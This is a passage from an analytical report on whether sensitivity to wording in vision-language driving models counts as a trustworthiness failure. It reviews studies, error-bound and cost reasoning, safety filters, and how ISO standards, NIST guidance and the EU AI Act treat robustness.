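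Stricter tests accept fewer answers, but those answers are more likely to be right. When an answer also stayed the same after translation and changes to the image, it was right 91% of the time, but only 43% of the questions passed. The team also used the stability of small open models to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. At 92% precision, this method identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, while Gemini's own confidence identified 21%. A developer could therefore be warned that a commercial model's answer may be wrong without querying the model repeatedly.

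Disagreement was a weaker sign of failure for robot arms. Li and colleagues measured it during the first five decisions of 500 runs, 51 of which failed. When they compared a random failed run with a random successful one, disagreement was higher in the failed run only 60% of the time. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the failures would also have flagged 67.5% of the successful runs, or about seven false alarms for every failure caught. However, disagreement gave some information from the first decision, while the other signals they tested became useful only later.

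They also found that such warnings can look more accurate than they are. Failed runs continued until time ran out, so they had more chances to show high disagreement. In another set of 500 runs, disagreement over the whole run seemed to predict failure well, with a figure of 84% instead of 60%. Over the first five decisions, the figure was 48%, no better than chance. The same problem could occur in simulated drives, because a stuck car may keep running until its time limit.

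No threshold can catch mistakes that a model makes in every wording, such as always answering "Going ahead".

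## Why sensitivity to wording counts as a trustworthiness failure

People can reasonably trust a driving model if its test results show how it will behave in use. Sensitivity to wording arguably undermines this trust. The right answer to a question about a road scene depends on the scene and on what the question means, so if a model gives conflicting answers to paraphrases, at least one is wrong. People and software will word the same question differently, so a score from one wording does not show how such a model will behave in use.

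AUTOTRUST similarly counts robustness to changes in language as part of trustworthiness. But there is a serious objection to each step of the argument.

### The right answer depends on the scene and the meaning

Whether a traffic light is red does not depend on how someone asks about it. But many driving questions call for judgment, and careful drivers can look at the same road and give opposite answers, so it is unclear which answer a model should have given.

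For *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about 20 five-second dashcam clips to ten VLMs and to 20 students with driver's licenses, ten in Lima and ten in New York City. Each clip had 20 questions, which covered facts, ratings from 1 to 10, hypothetical events and reasoning about the traffic. From 200 clips, the team chose the 20 on which VLMs had disagreed most, so the answers would probably match more often in ordinary traffic.

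In one Lima clip, a man walks into the car's path. When the team asked whether it was safe for pedestrians to cross, one participant said yes, because the cars were moving slowly enough for drivers to react. Another said no, because there was no crossing and traffic was approaching.

The researchers also estimated how closely any respondent could match the people, given how much the people differed from each other. On hypothetical questions, such as what would have had to happen for the driver to crash, the models matched people more closely than this estimate, which the researchers attribute to strong disagreement among the people. On ratings and reasoning questions, the models fell below the range that human disagreement would explain, and on factual questions they were within it.

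Disagreement between people is different from one person giving conflicting answers. The participant who thought the crossing was safe should also answer yes to "Can pedestrians cross safely right now?" For questions of judgment, the premise should therefore be only that the answer does not depend on the phrasing, though it may depend on the respondent's standards. A model that calls the crossing safe under one wording and unsafe under another has not applied any standard consistently, even if a sensible driver might give either answer.

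People don't fully meet this requirement either. Survey researchers have long known that wording affects people's answers, so a fair test would compare how often people and models change their answers when given the same paraphrases. *Robusto-2* can't provide that comparison, because each participant answered each question once and nobody reworded the questions. It also measures agreement rather than correctness, so two models that make the same mistake look as similar as two that are both right.

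In that study, each VLM answered every question 20 times, and its ratings of the same clip had an average standard deviation of 1.13 points, compared with 0.85 points between clips. A one-point change in a hazard rating after a rewording is therefore weak evidence that the wording had any effect.

### People and software word the same request differently

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer played 48 routes through three navigation apps and compared the instructions for 170 maneuvers that all three announced.

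| The instruction mentions | Apple Maps | Google Maps | Waze |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distance | 48.2% | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| A fixed object, such as a stop sign | 64.7% | 67.1% | 38.2% |
| A traffic light | 17.1% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

The passenger in the same study never stated a distance, while Google Maps gave one for about a third of the same maneuvers. These instructions contain different information, so they are not strict paraphrases, but a car should make the same turn after any of them.

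Developers can respond that this variety in wording doesn't have to reach the driving model. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such a design for a robotaxi. A language model restates the passenger's request as one of three instructions (drive faster, drive more carefully or stop) and asks the passenger to confirm it. The software then sends the driving controller only the number for that instruction (0, 1 or 2), so two passengers who confirm the same instruction produce the same input, however they phrased their requests.

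This design protects the controller, but the language model still has to interpret requests phrased in different ways. Confirmation is a safeguard when the passenger has time to correct a mistake, but it is less useful for "turn right here". A request to pull up at a particular entrance doesn't fit any of the three commands.

A fixed prompt is a better safeguard against sensitivity to wording when no passenger is involved, because wordings the model never receives can't change its answers. But the text may still vary within a fixed template. In the DriveLM design, for example, the software inserts earlier answers into later questions.

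Choosing the prompt that scores best can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose ten wordings all have a true accuracy of 75%, and a developer tests each on a separate sample of 200 scenes. Each score has a standard error of about 3.1 points, and the best of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the winning prompt scores almost 80% on average. Testing all ten on the same scenes usually reduces this effect, and testing the chosen prompt on new scenes removes it.

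### Conflicting answers include a wrong one

If a yes-or-no question has a definite answer and two wordings mean the same thing, "yes" to one and "no" to the other cannot both be right. This makes it possible to detect errors without knowing the correct answers. For two wordings of each question:

average error rate = *d*/2 + *b*

When a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one answer is wrong. If the answers differ on 20% of the questions, at least 10% of all the answers are therefore wrong, and the share is higher if both answers to some questions are wrong. A developer could calculate this minimum for unlabeled recordings, though paraphrases that change a question's meaning would inflate it.

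The argument is weaker for actions, because a scene can allow several good ones. On an open road, a car may follow a slow truck or pass it, and a passenger who asked only to reach the airport may not care which. Some changes are also too small to matter. In ICR-Drive, one paraphrase changed the timing and path of a turn, but the car still completed it. LMDrive also scored higher with paraphrases on the longer routes.

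A flip rate is therefore a poor measure of danger unless it takes the consequences into account. Gangisetty and colleagues point out that a wrong "yes" may report a hazard that is not there, while a wrong "no" may suppress a real warning. One way to include such differences is:

expected cost = Σ *r*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, with the sum over all kinds of error *i*

where *r*ᵢ is how often rewording causes that kind of error and *c*ᵢ is how much harm it does. Suppose rewording makes one model recommend headlights at noon in 10% of cases, at a cost of 1 each time. It makes another model overlook a pedestrian in 2% of cases, at a cost of 100. The expected cost is 0.1 for the first model and 2 for the second, although the second model's errors are five times rarer. (The costs are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on.)

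Harmless changes in the model's answer can still be useful evidence during development, because they show that phrasing affects the model. They don't prove that its answer would also change in a dangerous scene, which only a test on such scenes can determine.

### One wording is a narrow sample of use

A benchmark average usually gives every prompt the same weight. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation* (2024) notes that this treats the prompts as a representative sample of real use, although the range of real prompts is usually not well defined. With one wording per question, the sample contains almost no information about phrasing.

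For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the developer's wording and 70% of the time with other wordings. If only 5% of users choose the developer's wording, the model's overall accuracy for users is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 70% = 70.5%. A published score based on the developer's wording would be almost ten points too high. A benchmark with ten machine-written paraphrases has a similar weakness, because passengers may not speak like any of them. Recordings of real requests would give a better estimate of how much weight each wording should get.

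Even an accurate score for the model might be a poor measure of the car's safety, because a separate safety system can check each planned path and reject any that leads to a collision, however the question was worded. This is the best reason to doubt that sensitivity to wording will injure anyone.

A system that checks only for danger will accept a safe path to the wrong place. When You and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations built from real recordings, it earned a perfect safety score and 97.17 for progress along the reference path, but it completed none of the pairs of opposite requests. Similarly, Hamid and colleagues found that LMDrive completed less of the short routes when given template paraphrases, but its score for avoiding collisions and violations fell only from 0.935 to 0.934, so a collision check would have had little to correct.

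Hamid and colleagues argue that such failures are more than a user-experience problem. The numbers support this claim if "failure" includes not going where the passenger asked, but they are weaker evidence of physical danger.

A safety system could also check whether a request suits the scene. *Cartender* adds a gate that reduces the influence of an instruction when it seems incompatible with what the model sees. With the gate, the model followed 14.18% of unsupported requests, down from 53.36%, though the test used fixed recordings rather than continuous driving. Such a gate also has no obvious way to catch a misunderstanding that leads to a feasible maneuver, such as a left turn instead of a right turn at an open crossroads.

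Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a filter cannot undo physical harm afterward, and that a check that adds delay can make a correct decision come too late. A safety system reduces the risk from a bad output but does not correct the output itself. It also helps less if it relies on the VLM it is checking to interpret the scene, because it may then repeat that model's mistake.

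### Explaining, advising and driving

Roy and colleagues describe a shift in driving research from using language to describe scenes toward using it to influence the vehicle directly. The argument about wording applies differently depending on how directly language influences the vehicle.

Gangisetty and colleagues note that in safety-critical situations, understanding why a system made a decision is often as important as the decision itself. Users who ask a model to explain a decision choose their own wording, and they may rephrase the question if the first answer was unclear. If rephrasing changes the answer from "the car stopped for a pedestrian" to "no pedestrian was involved," neither a passenger nor a crash investigator can tell which account is true.

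Two explanations of the same stop can differ without contradicting each other, since a car can stop both for a pedestrian and for a red light. Differing explanations are therefore strong evidence against trusting the model when they exclude each other, but weak evidence when they only mention different causes. Contradictory explanations usually harm trust before they harm safety, because the car has already acted when the model explains why. Consistent explanations wouldn't be enough to earn trust, since a model could invent the same false reason every time.

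The case for counting sensitivity to wording as a trustworthiness failure is weakest for a model that advises a planner through a fixed prompt. Passengers' phrasing doesn't reach the model, the planner may combine its advice with other information, and a safety system can check the result. The model's accuracy with the prompt the car uses matters most. Wording becomes important again when a developer edits the prompt, replaces the model, or lets the software insert generated text. Each of these changes requires a new test, because the old score was measured with a different prompt or model.

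The argument that sensitivity to wording is a trustworthiness failure is strongest for a model that drives on request. Passengers can say almost anything, they may have only a few seconds to correct a mistake, and the model's output controls the car. A confirmation step or a reliable translation of requests into commands would weaken the argument, but only for requests that the commands can express.

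Consistency is also not enough for this use. You et al. define instruction following as choosing the requested behavior from several safe and feasible ones, and giving an appropriate safe response when a request conflicts with safety. Most successes in their tests were one-sided, so a developer should require that a model behave differently for different requests before crediting it for behaving the same way after a paraphrase.

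### What standards and law require

Researchers often describe robustness to wording as a requirement. Hamid and colleagues, for example, cite research on testing language software in which stable behavior under paraphrasing is a core requirement for deployment. This is a research principle, while safety standards and laws mostly use broader terms.

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. A car whose parts all work as designed can still be dangerous if the specification has a gap or the technology can't handle the situation, such as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in low sunlight. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety risks in road vehicles from inadequate AI outputs as well as from errors in AI components.

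A model that turns the wrong way after a paraphrase fits both descriptions if the turn creates a hazard, because neither requires a component to have broken. Developers could sensibly include phrasing among the conditions they test under these standards. But this is an inference from general language, since neither standard's scope statement mentions how questions or instructions are worded. A harmless detour would also be hard to classify as a safety hazard under either standard.

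In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats validity and reliability as the foundation of trustworthy AI and describes robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances. In its Generative AI Profile (2024), NIST warns in a passage on testing before deployment that "prompt sensitivity" is likely to widen the gap between benchmarks and real-world use. This supports the claim that a score from one wording can mislead. However, the passage covers generative AI in general rather than driving, and it sets no limit on how often an answer may change.

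Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle." The quoted phrase requires a system to maintain those levels over time, not to give consistent answers to paraphrased questions.

The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that high-risk systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults. The article itself comes closest to addressing wording where it includes those that arise from a system's interaction with people. A lawyer could argue that this covers a passenger's unexpected wording, but the article doesn't mention it. Even the general terms are open to dispute, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these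 provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to most AI in cars. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in the EU, an authority must approve it under separate vehicle regulations, which the AI Act lists in Section B of its Annex I. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 generally apply to high-risk systems in products covered by those regulations.

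Under the amended Act, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it only provides convenience or user assistance without affecting safety. A model that steers would therefore be a safety component, while one that only tells passengers why the car stopped probably would not. These examples are an interpretation of the definition and don't appear in the law.

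Article 15 can still affect cars indirectly. Under some of the articles that do apply, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain further rules under the vehicle regulations. Those rules could require tests with paraphrased requests, but Article 15 doesn't oblige the Commission to include them.
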